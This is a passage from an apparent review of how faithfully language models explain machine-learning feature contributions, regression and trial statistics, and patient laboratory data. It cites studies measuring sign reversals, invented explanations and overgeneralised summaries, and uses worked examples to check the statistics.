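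The predicted risk also needs an average next to it. Suppose the hospital's alert goes off at 10%, and another patient's contributions are all negative and add up to −0.50. The output is −1.50 − 0.50 = −2.00, a risk of 12%, so the alert goes off although every feature lowered the risk. The correct explanation is that even an average patient, with a risk of 18%, would set it off. A language model can't write that if the prompt leaves out the 18%. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt contained the predicted probability and the threshold but no average prediction.

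A prompt can also contain too much information. Pan's included how long the patient actually lived, which no doctor could know at the time of the prediction. The narrative printed in the thesis describes the prediction as longer than the observed 1,359 days and gives "other positive factors not listed" as a possible explanation, although Pan had instructed the language model not to judge the prediction.

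Detailed instructions help. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four language models from 2024 the same tables with long or short instructions. The models stated 96% to 99% of the signs correctly in their narratives with the long instructions, which told them to emphasise sign and rank, and 77% to 92% with the short ones. But researchers can also ask for things that the table doesn't contain. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked why the most important features mattered and what the person should do next, and SHAP values don't show either.

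### How often five language models got the direction wrong

In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues published detailed measurements from four non-medical datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records, and data on American law students. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The four forests predicted who would be a bad credit risk, leave their employer, fail the final school year or fail the bar exam. From each dataset they picked 100 people whose prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Five language models explained each decision in up to 250 words, using the three features with the largest contributions. A sixth model extracted the claims for comparison with the table.

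| Language model | Correct values | Correct signs | Correct ranks | Correct signs on its worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 97.7% (students) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 91.7% (students) |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% (credit) |
| Ministral 14B (December 2025) | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% (credit) |
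| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% (credit) |

Copying numbers was the easiest part for every model. In most rank errors, the model named the right three features but in the wrong order. A single swap counts as two errors, so the rank column exaggerates the problem.

The scores in the sign column overstate how well the models did. Of all sign errors, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, and Claude with 3%. Together, these figures imply that very roughly 40% of the top features were favourable. A program that labelled every feature unfavourable would therefore have scored about 60%, not far below GPT-4o mini.

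The share of narratives with at least one wrong sign matters more to a reader. If errors fell independently on the three features, that share would be about 4% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o mini. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make both shares somewhat lower. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote 60 narratives themselves, about 97% of their signs were correct, counting unclear sentences as errors. Claude's result is similar, though on different cases.

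### Why the narratives reversed the sign

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives and found two mechanisms. In one, the language model reports the effect a feature would be expected to have instead of the contribution it was given. GPT-4o mini thus presented one to five years of work experience as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. In the credit data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" were all favourable. GPT-4o mini never described any of them correctly, whereas Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. The SHAP tables in this study were genuine, whereas Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had provoked such errors with reversed ones.

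In the other mechanism, the language model invents a reason because nothing in its prompt supports the decision. Both Mistral models did this for students whose top features all pointed towards passing. These students, a third of the total, still faced remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failing. The true reason could have been the low threshold or the combined effect of smaller contributions, but the prompt included neither the average prediction nor the smaller contributions.

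GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. It replaced an employee's value for a feature with the most common value among favourably rated employees and based the explanation on that. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", which "might suggest a lack of confidence" in their current role.

An August 2026 audit of a credit-risk system, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one such failure. Its prompt used average scores from SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The predicted risk of default was 94%, and the size of the loan contributed by far the most. The explanation from phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, housing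 and venture plans, and left out the size of the loan. Of these four checkable claims, only the one about housing was right, because the other three features had lowered the predicted risk.

The prompt listed features and stated in words whether each one increased or decreased the risk. Age wasn't in that list, but it appeared in the applicant's profile, which the prompt also contained. The prompt also called for a comparison with typical cases but included no data on them, and phi-2 wrote that the case resembled "other high-risk cases".

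The audit attributes the reversed signs to phi-2's prior associations about credit. That is plausible for the venture plans, which sound risky, but not for the income, since a language model would presumably associate a good income with lower risk, as the prompt did. The need to justify a 94% risk explains that error better. A single narrative from a small model can't establish an error rate, but it shows that clear instructions and correct input don't guarantee an accurate one. A program could have caught all three errors by comparing the text with the contributions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) goes further and returns such errors to a language model with feedback.

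### Why some groups get worse explanations

A language model that makes the same mistakes about everyone can still give some groups worse explanations. GPT-4o mini misdescribed one to five years of experience 95% of the time, and 53% of the women and 26% of the men in the sample had that much experience. If experience was the top feature for everyone in that range, this error alone would make the model get the top feature's sign wrong for about 50% of women and 25% of men. GPT-4o mini actually got that sign right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

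GPT-4o mini got the top feature's sign right for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones. Younger employees were also more likely to have little experience. To test whether age itself caused the difference, Van den Bulck and colleagues described the young employees as older and changed nothing else. GPT-4o mini then got the sign right for 32% of them, so the difference came from the experience values, not the stated age.

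Leaving a personal characteristic out of the prompt doesn't prevent these errors. Even when the prompt omitted students' health, Ministral 14B got 56% of the signs right for students in poor health and 75% for those in good health. Students in poor health more often had three reassuring features and an unfavourable decision. Claude and GPT-4.1 made few errors, so they showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

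The models did treat groups differently in other ways. When the prompt gave the race and gender of law school applicants, Claude added a disclaimer for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, saying that neither race nor gender had played a role. Describing the same non-white applicants as white lowered their rate of disclaimers to 10%. The disclaimers took up part of the 250 words, and narratives that contained one mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and changing only the stated sex from girl to boy made its writing only as positive as it was for the boys.

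Leaving out the characteristic mostly removed these differences in content and tone. Omitting it will often be impossible in medicine, where age and sex may be inputs to the prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues acknowledge that a medical explanation may need them. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small models in this study were the least accurate.

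### The patient with asthma

The tendency to restore the expected sign would be most dangerous in a case like the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the pattern to a 1990s research project that tested ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

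Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 6% die after intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The data contain only the 6% rate for patients with asthma, so a model that learns from them correctly gives asthma a negative contribution to predicted risk. If a doctor then sends a patient with asthma home as low-risk, that patient's risk of death is 20%. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* likewise explains that people with asthma have less risk only if they get fast and aggressive treatment.

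On one dataset, the project's neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still rejected the network because they reasoned that if the readable rules contained the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too, and might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. A narrative saying that asthma raised the risk would have hidden the pattern that made them cautious.

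"Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" reports the contribution correctly, but without comment it may reassure a doctor who is deciding whether to admit the patient.

A more useful narrative would report the negative contribution, state that it conflicts with medical knowledge, and warn against using it as a reason to treat less. It might add that intensive treatment probably explains the pattern, but nothing in the table supports that explanation. Caruana and colleagues found in a newer model that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause but called for further investigation. A language model can write a convincing reason for any contribution with a surprising sign, including one caused by a data error, so it is safer to call the pattern unexplained until someone has investigated it.

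Pan tried to handle such conflicts by prompting the language model to explain what the prediction model had learned from its data. In the printed narrative, a normal haemoglobin of 15.4 g/dL had shortened the predicted survival. The language model reported this and explained that "the model associates higher hemoglobin with worse outcomes". This was better than reversing the sign, but the explanation still went beyond the table, because one patient's contribution doesn't show whether the prediction gets worse as haemoglobin rises.

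### From contribution to cause

A feature's contribution is its effect on the model's prediction, which can differ from its effect on what happens to the patient. Treatment, as with asthma, is only one reason for such a difference.

The decision to measure something can also carry information. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a blood urea nitrogen of 0, because hospitals recorded 0 when they hadn't done this kidney test or assumed a normal result. Skipping the test doesn't itself lower risk, but the model gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. A language model without information about this coding might also describe the 0 as an actual laboratory result.

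Drugs often indicate how ill a patient is. Caruana and colleagues describe a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. The largest contributions to that prediction came from prednisone, several chemotherapy drugs and an anti-nausea drug. The researchers read this as a sign of cancer that wasn't responding to treatment, and they stress that their model isn't causal. The sentence "Prednisone raised this patient's risk of readmission" would make the higher risk look like a side effect, and a patient who read it might stop taking the drug.

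A real cause can also have almost no contribution if another feature already contains the same information. In the credit audit, previous defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 features because the lender's loan grade already reflected them. A hospital model that includes an early-warning score might give little weight to blood pressure, which is part of many such scores. A narrative based on that model could then leave out blood pressure even when it is the problem a doctor needs to treat.

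Advice makes the confusion worse, because it assumes that changing a feature will change the outcome. In a narrative printed by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every value, sign and rank right, but ended by advising the applicant to ask for a shorter loan and perhaps a smaller one. The length of the loan was the top feature, but the prompt contained no contribution for the amount, and SHAP values can't be used to tell whether either change would make the applicant more likely to repay. Similarly, a checker that scores only values, signs and ranks would pass a narrative that advised the kidney patient to stay on the statin because its contribution was −0.20.

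"The model gives a lower predicted risk to patients like this who take a statin" is safer wording than "the statin lowers the risk", because it doesn't claim that the statin caused the difference. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* told its language model not to draw causal conclusions or recommend treatment. Such an instruction is sensible but may not be enough. GPT-4o mini and both Mistral models brought students' health into their explanations after being told that the predictions didn't use it.

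### Clinical studies that measured errors

Researchers are already building such systems for hospitals. For example, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine risk estimates and SHAP values to produce text for critical care in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*. Very few clinical studies seem to have counted how often the text contradicts the contributions, and none of the studies below gives a rate of sign errors for individual features.

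In the intensive care study by Zhu and colleagues, the language model had to guess the three most important features, and half of the 14 scored explanations from a single prompt named none of them. The explanations scored 93% for direction, but this score measured only whether the text as a whole agreed with the predicted level of risk, so an explanation could pass while reversing the effects of individual features. A program did all the scoring, without clinicians.

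Pan compared five locally run language models and judged only one, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, consistent with the SHAP values. Pan notes that Yi 34B got the direction of contributions wrong even though its medical reasoning was valid, which makes such errors hard to notice. The thesis gives each model a tick or a cross but doesn't report the number of narratives or errors.

*NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, reports that its narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP contribution. This coverage depends on which features a narrative mentions, not on whether it describes them correctly. The faulty narrative about the invented kidney patient mentioned age, creatinine and blood pressure, which account for 1.6 of the 1.8 log-odds in the table when signs are ignored. It would therefore score 89% despite giving the wrong creatinine value, a wrong sign and the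 wrong main reason.

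## Interpreting regression tables, p-values and trial results

Unlike feature contributions, which describe one prediction and usually come without a margin of error, statistical output describes a group of patients, and much of it concerns how much chance could have affected the result. When a researcher or doctor asks a language model to explain such output, the model can copy every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

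### One result and one wrong sentence

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 650 patients to a drug and 650 to a placebo. On placebo 260 patients die (40%), and on the drug 235 die (36%). A logistic regression gives an odds ratio of 0.85, a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.06, and p = 0.15. A language model is given only these figures and writes, "The drug cut deaths by 15%."

The 15% is a fall in the odds, here deaths divided by survivors. They are 260/390 = 0.667 on placebo and 235/415 = 0.566 on the drug, and the second divided by the first is 0.85. Most readers will take the sentence to be about risk, the share of all patients who die. Converting an odds ratio into a risk requires the risk on placebo:

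$$\text{odds on the drug}=0.85\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}=0.567,\qquad \text{risk on the drug}=\frac{0.567}{1+0.567}=0.36$$

The risk of death falls from 40% to about 36%, which is roughly four fewer deaths per 100 patients and a relative fall of about 10%. The language model couldn't have worked this out because nobody gave it the starting risk of 40%. If the regression also adjusts for age or other features, the conversion is only approximate.

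Odds and risk are nearly equal when an outcome is rare. In an example from training slides by Cochrane (2022), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, 5 of 65 people have a headache, which is a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083. When 130 of 165 people are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71. A language model that treats every odds ratio as a risk ratio will therefore be nearly right about rare side effects but clearly wrong about common outcomes.

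The sentence also leaves out the confidence interval, which includes 1, the value for no difference. As BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* explains, if researchers repeated a study endlessly, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. This doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. With a placebo risk of 40%, the ends of this interval correspond to risks of 31% and 41% on the drug, so the result is compatible with anything from about nine fewer deaths per 100 patients to about one more.

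*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* defines a p-value as the probability of data at least as extreme as those obtained if there is no true difference and the statistical model is right. If the drug did nothing, about 15% of trials like this one would still show a difference at least this large in either direction. This doesn't mean there is a 15% chance that the drug doesn't work. A grounded explanation could read: "In this trial 36% of patients died on the drug and 40% on placebo. Chance could explain the difference, and the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit or a slight harm."

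### Checking that the figures fit together

The interval and the p-value come from the same information, so a reader can recompute one from the other. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the P value from a confidence interval*, give the steps. Ratios need logarithms first, because, as the Cochrane Handbook chapter by Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, notes, statisticians typically analyse them on a logarithmic scale. For the invented trial:

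$$SE=\frac{\ln 1.06-\ln 0.68}{2\times1.96}=0.113,\qquad z=\frac{\ln 0.85}{SE}=-1.44$$

$$p\approx\exp\left(-0.717\,|z|-0.416\,z^2\right)=0.15$$

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated trials, and z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and no effect. Because the published figures are rounded, any p-value from about 0.13 to 0.18 would fit them. If an explanation gave p = 0.015 with the same interval, one of its numbers must be wrong.

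A quicker check is to multiply the two ends of the interval and take the square root, which should give the odds ratio. Here √(0.68 × 1.06) = 0.85. If the language model had miscopied the upper end as 0.96, the result would look statistically significant, but the square root would be 0.81. Both checks assume that the interval is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, which may not be true with some methods for small samples. Neither check would catch the error in "the drug cut deaths by 15%", because there the model has misinterpreted figures that are consistent with each other.

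Readers may not notice a contradiction even when no calculation is needed. In *Not a panacea*, a study of medical students, one abstract described a drug as significantly lowering LDL cholesterol, but the group means in some versions showed slightly higher cholesterol on the drug. Participants could comment on the abstracts, but none mentioned the mismatch.

### Either side of p = 0.05

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that there is no effect, although *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes researchers as commonly reading it that way. For the invented drug, that reading would be "the drug has no effect on mortality", but the interval includes a reduction of nine deaths per 100 patients. In a French trial of nicotine patches in pregnancy, used as a teaching case in *Confidence intervals,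 P values, and statistical significance*, 5.5% of women on the patch and 5.1% on placebo stopped smoking completely. The odds ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.60, so the patch might have more than halved the odds of stopping or more than doubled them.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether language models treat the line in the same way. In August and September 2024 they gave twelve models multiple-choice questions about invented studies and changed only the p-value, asking each version 100 times. In one question, the models had to say which group of cancer patients had lived longer, given averages of 8.2 and 7.5 months. The p-value is irrelevant there, because 8.2 is larger than 7.5. In the other two, they had to say which of two drugs, with recovery rates of 52% and 44%, gave a new patient the better chance of recovery,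 and which one doctors should prescribe.

These are the numbers of correct answers out of 100 at p = 0.049 and then at p = 0.051, for five of the models, as printed in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*:

| Model | Which group lived longer | Better chance for a new patient | Which drug to prescribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, then 94 | 100, then 31 | 100, then 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100, then 100 | 100, then 0 | 100, then 100 |
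| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100, then 100 | 100, then 0 | 100, then 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, then 0 | 100, then 0 | 100, then 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero in the first column, but it answered correctly every time when the answer options began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, did best, but perhaps not because it understood p-values. When the researchers added the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values to the question about a new patient, Haiku's score at p = 0.051 fell from 100 to 0, and GPT-4o's fell from 31 to 3. One of those principles is that conclusions should not be based only on whether p crosses a threshold.

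The answer key for the second question is open to dispute. McShane and colleagues count the drug with more recoveries as correct at any p-value, whereas a cautious statistician might choose "cannot be determined". They argue that if every size of benefit or harm was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the better-looking drug really is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. One can reject the assumption, but no reasonable view of the evidence changes completely between those two p-values. For the invented drug, the same formula gives 92.5%, which is probably too high, since many drugs that reach a trial turn out to do little.

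OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, also switched its answers when the p-value crossed 0.05 on both questions about drugs. All of these models are now old, and the main tests allowed only a letter as an answer, so the results don't give an error rate for the paragraphs that current models write.

Models can also make the opposite error by presenting a non-significant result as an effect that is almost established. "Mortality showed a trend towards significance" suggests that a trial with more patients would have confirmed the drug's benefit, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that more data can just as well move the p-value away from the threshold.

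People do badly at this too. McShane and Gal had earlier asked academic researchers the same three questions, and they answered correctly much more often when p was below 0.05. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 19% of 397 doctors, dentists and medical students interpreted a significant result correctly. In another, 29% of 247 Australian general practitioners did. About a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. Lytsy and colleagues also found survey questions with no correct option or a wrong answer key, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

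Among Australian students in the review, 39% took non-significant results to mean "no effect" when they saw significance tests, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals. That is a reason to ask a language model for the confidence interval, expressed as deaths per 100 patients, and to discourage the word "significant". The student results don't show whether this reduces the models' own errors, and the experience with the six principles suggests testing it first.

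### Causes, subgroups and missing patients

The same row of output could come from a study in which doctors chose who got the drug. If they gave it mostly to fitter patients, a model that wrote "the drug lowers mortality" would be inventing a cause, as in the claim that the statin protected the kidney patient. Regression tables often don't mention the study design, so a language model that sees only the table has to guess it. Adjusting for age and illness helps only as far as the dataset records the relevant differences between the groups.

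Subgroups cause a different error. Suppose the odds ratio in the invented trial is 0.70 for women (interval 0.51 to 0.97) and 1.02 for men (0.75 to 1.39). "The drug works in women but not in men" seems to follow, because one interval excludes 1 and the other doesn't. But the claim is about the difference between the sexes, and that needs its own test:

$$z=\frac{\ln 0.70-\ln 1.02}{\sqrt{0.164^2+0.157^2}}=-1.66,\qquad p\approx0.10$$

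The two numbers under the root are the standard errors for women and men, calculated from the intervals as before. A difference this large would turn up in about one trial in ten even if the drug worked equally well in both sexes. The chance of finding at least one such difference would be higher if the researchers had also compared old with young patients and smokers with non-smokers. *Abandon Statistical Significance* cites Gelman and Stern's demonstration that applied researchers often overlook this point.

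A language model asked to explain the subgroup result may add a plausible mechanism, such as oestrogen improving the drug's absorption. Nothing in the statistical output supports that mechanism, and adding it makes a difference that may be noise look like a real effect.

The output may not show missing patients. The benefit in the invented trial is 25 fewer deaths. If the investigators lost touch with 25 patients on the drug and counted them as alive, but all 25 had died, the two groups would have had equal death rates. That is an extreme case, but an explanation should at least include the number of patients lost from each group, or a note that the output omits it.

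### Summaries that claim more than the study

Several research groups have tested models on published abstracts or trial records instead of tables. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. They recorded whether the conclusions dropped a limit on which or how many people a finding covered, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo.

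Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained many more, and for some models the number rose when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model (tested March 2025) | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | With the request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
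| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Some of these changes are minor. A summary counts as broader even if it only turns "was associated" into "is associated", a change few doctors would act on. It is more serious to present an association as a cause. One abstract reported that among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

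Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with doctors who summarise research for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles. The paper describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations, but that figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, so the ratio of the two shares must be smaller. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of shares. For example, the paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise than the abstracts, but a rise from 20 to 89 per hundred is a factor of about 4.5. A Utrecht University press text, published by Healthcare in Europe as *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings*, repeated the "nearly five times" and described the broad conclusions as "inaccurate", which the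 study did not establish. The models clearly generalised more than the experts, but the human writers who reported this result made the same mistake as in "the drug cut deaths by 15%".

A summary can also mislead by following its source closely. Researchers often describe disappointing results in favourable language, known as *spin*. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin. One trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for progression was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14, and tumours responded in 17.5% of patients on each treatment. The original abstract described treatment A as "at least as effective" and emphasised the median duration of response, 19.0 months against 10.8. Those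 medians come only from patients who responded, around 70 of 400, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups of responders are alike.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier study, cancer specialists had rated this likelihood 0.71 points higher, on average, when they read the version with spin. The difference was larger for all 22 models. Part of it may be legitimate, because some neutral versions included results that the originals had left out, such as deaths in the breast cancer trial. But the specialists had read the same pairs, so the added results alone don't explain why the difference was larger for the models.

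The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language for patients. Three models acting as judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the plain version came from an abstract with spin. No patients took part, so the effect on real readers is unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin in 97% of cases when asked directly, but even models that were good at recognising spin gave higher ratings to abstracts that contained it. Yun and colleagues report that suitable prompts can reduce the effect. A user could ask the model to give the result for the trial's main outcome first and to point out any spin in the abstract.

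Giving a model a trial's registered results keeps the authors' wording out of its input, but doesn't prevent unsupported claims. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the registry records of 200 completed trials. The prompts asked for summaries for doctors, patients and insurers, and forbade any information from outside the record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score was 2.73 for correct use of significance and confidence intervals, 2.29 for numerical accuracy and only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. At least 45% of the summaries must have scored a 1 on that last measure to produce such a low average. The scores are rough because they come from a single annotator, but they suggest that the models handled the statistics better than the conclusions they drew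 from them.

Williams then added related research abstracts to the prompts and rescored all 1,800 summaries with a program that estimates how probable each sentence is, given the record. The average probability rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001), which is statistically significant but tiny in practical terms. The p-value is also too small, because the test treated the summaries as independent although nine came from each trial.

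### ChatGPT as the analyst

Some users upload patient data and have the language model run the statistics. Early comparisons were encouraging for simple tasks. Shahrul and Syed Mohamed (2024), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Statistical Product and Service Solutions (SPSS) and ChatGPT-4*, got identical results from ChatGPT and the standard program SPSS for t-tests and simple regressions. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4.0's data analytic proficiency in epidemiological studies* found consistent descriptive statistics, with minor differences in group comparisons and correlations.

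Ruta, Gaidici and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics*, studied how much the user needs to know. They gave GPT-4, which could write and run Python code, hospital records of 2,740 American patients who had had both a stroke and a heart attack. GPT-4 calculated every mean, median and spread correctly. The researchers then asked it eight research questions, ten times each, and counted an answer as correct only if the test statistic and p-value were within 1% of the expected values.

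| What the prompt contained | Expected test chosen | Expected values obtained |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the variables | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Also how to clean the data and check assumptions | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Also the name of a suitable test | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Of the 77 recorded errors, 51 came from the choice of test and none from arithmetic. Some of those choices may have been defensible. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the expected t-test to compare men's and women's hospital charges, but a few very high bills usually skew such data, and many statisticians would prefer another test. The 32.5% figure therefore measures agreement with one biostatistician's plan and probably understates how often the analysis was reasonable.

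Other errors would be hard to spot in a written explanation. In one run GPT-4 filled in a missing value with the median, and in another it wrongly removed outliers. With the shortest prompt it correctly chose the chi-square test in all ten runs, but its results never matched the expected values because the Python function applies a small-sample correction unless the user turns it off. With 2,740 patients the correction would hardly have changed the conclusion, but a reader would not have known that GPT-4 had applied it.

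A language model can calculate a result correctly and still misinterpret it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, found that several language models gave answers that were procedurally correct but conceptually incomplete or misleading. For example, a model can fit the regression for the invented trial in code, correctly report an estimate of 0.85, a confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.06 and a p-value of 0.15, and then write that the drug cut deaths by 15%, even though the interval includes 1, which means no effect.

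## Explaining a patient's test results, device readings and record

A patient's medical data are messier than a trial's results table, in which someone has already chosen, labelled and converted the numbers. The data come from several laboratories, devices and doctors over many years, and software often has to select a small part to give the language model. In the process, a number can lose the context that gives it meaning, so the model can copy it correctly and still misinform the patient.

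### How a correct number leads to a wrong explanation

The invented kidney patient has a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. If it was 1.1 at a check-up last month, it has nearly doubled, and the patient probably has an acute kidney injury. If it has been around 2.0 for years, the patient has stable chronic kidney disease. The explanation depends on an older result, which the language model may not receive.

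*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) examines a summary tool that the software company Epic built into its hospital record system. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 6,000 English words, including the summary. One doctor complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes. A trial registration republished by Syfrah describes a version of Epic's tool that takes up to 30 notes or 24,000 characters and picks recent notes unless the doctor chooses others. For the kidney patient, the recent notes would contain the 2.1 but could easily leave out the check-up. Newer models accept far more text, although Kahl and colleagues warn that longer input can confuse them.

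Tests with similar names are easy to confuse when they use the same units. Some laboratories report urea, and others report only the nitrogen in it, which makes up a little under half of its weight. Both may use mg/dL. A urea of 40 mg/dL corresponds to a urea nitrogen of 40/2.14 = 19 mg/dL, which is within the usual range of roughly 7 to 20. If a model treated the 40 as urea nitrogen, its explanation would put a healthy patient's result at twice the upper limit.

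Language models don't always identify laboratory tests correctly. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews a study in which three chatbots were used to match 75 tests to their standard codes. The share of complete matches varied substantially between chatbots, and many partial matches differed in the measurement method.

A reference range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside it on any one test. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal flag is

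$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

Real tests are not independent, so the true figure is somewhat lower. But a language model that gives a medical reason for every flag will often be explaining flags that have no medical cause.

The right range also depends on the patient's circumstances. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 responses from a language model that advised clinicians in African primary care. In one, the model treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the evaluators considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The evaluators found made-up or clinically inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%), eight of which misinterpreted a clinical measurement in this way.

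Another response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, when the clinical note did not mention hydration. The study counted this as a contradiction of the note, but it is an unsupported addition that presents missing information as a reassuring finding. Similarly, the hospitals in the pneumonia data recorded a 0 for kidney tests that nobody had done.

A model can also misread the order of results. Suppose the kidney patient's creatinine was 1.1 on Monday, 2.1 on Wednesday and 1.5 on Friday. The kidneys are recovering but not back to normal. Many record systems put the newest result first, so the row reads 1.5, 2.1, 1.1. A model that assumed the last number was the most recent would report a full recovery.

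A laboratory can measure a blood sample correctly and still produce a misleading result, for example if fluid from the patient's drip has diluted the sample. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that GPT-4 was worse than trained healthcare professionals at recognising simulated cases of this contamination. An explanation that missed the contamination would agree with the source data but be wrong about the patient.

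### Laboratory reports and heart scans

Language models do best when they receive one complete report and only have to explain what it contains. In the most favourable study that Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review, D'Urso and colleagues gave 100 reports from three Italian laboratories with different equipment and reporting standards to a system based on Claude, and told it to interpret the results without diagnosing the patient. Three laboratory specialists found no technical errors and no *hallucinations* (content that the source contradicts or does not support). Of the 70 patients who rated the explanations, 90% were positive.

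Results differed between models in a preliminary comparison on 25 reports. Claude 3 Opus scored 100% for accuracy with a hallucination rate of 0%, GPT-4 scored 93.2% with a rate of 4.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.5% with a rate of 5.1%. Finding no errors in 100 reports also does not rule out a small error rate. If 3% of all such reports had an error, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.97^100 = 0.048).

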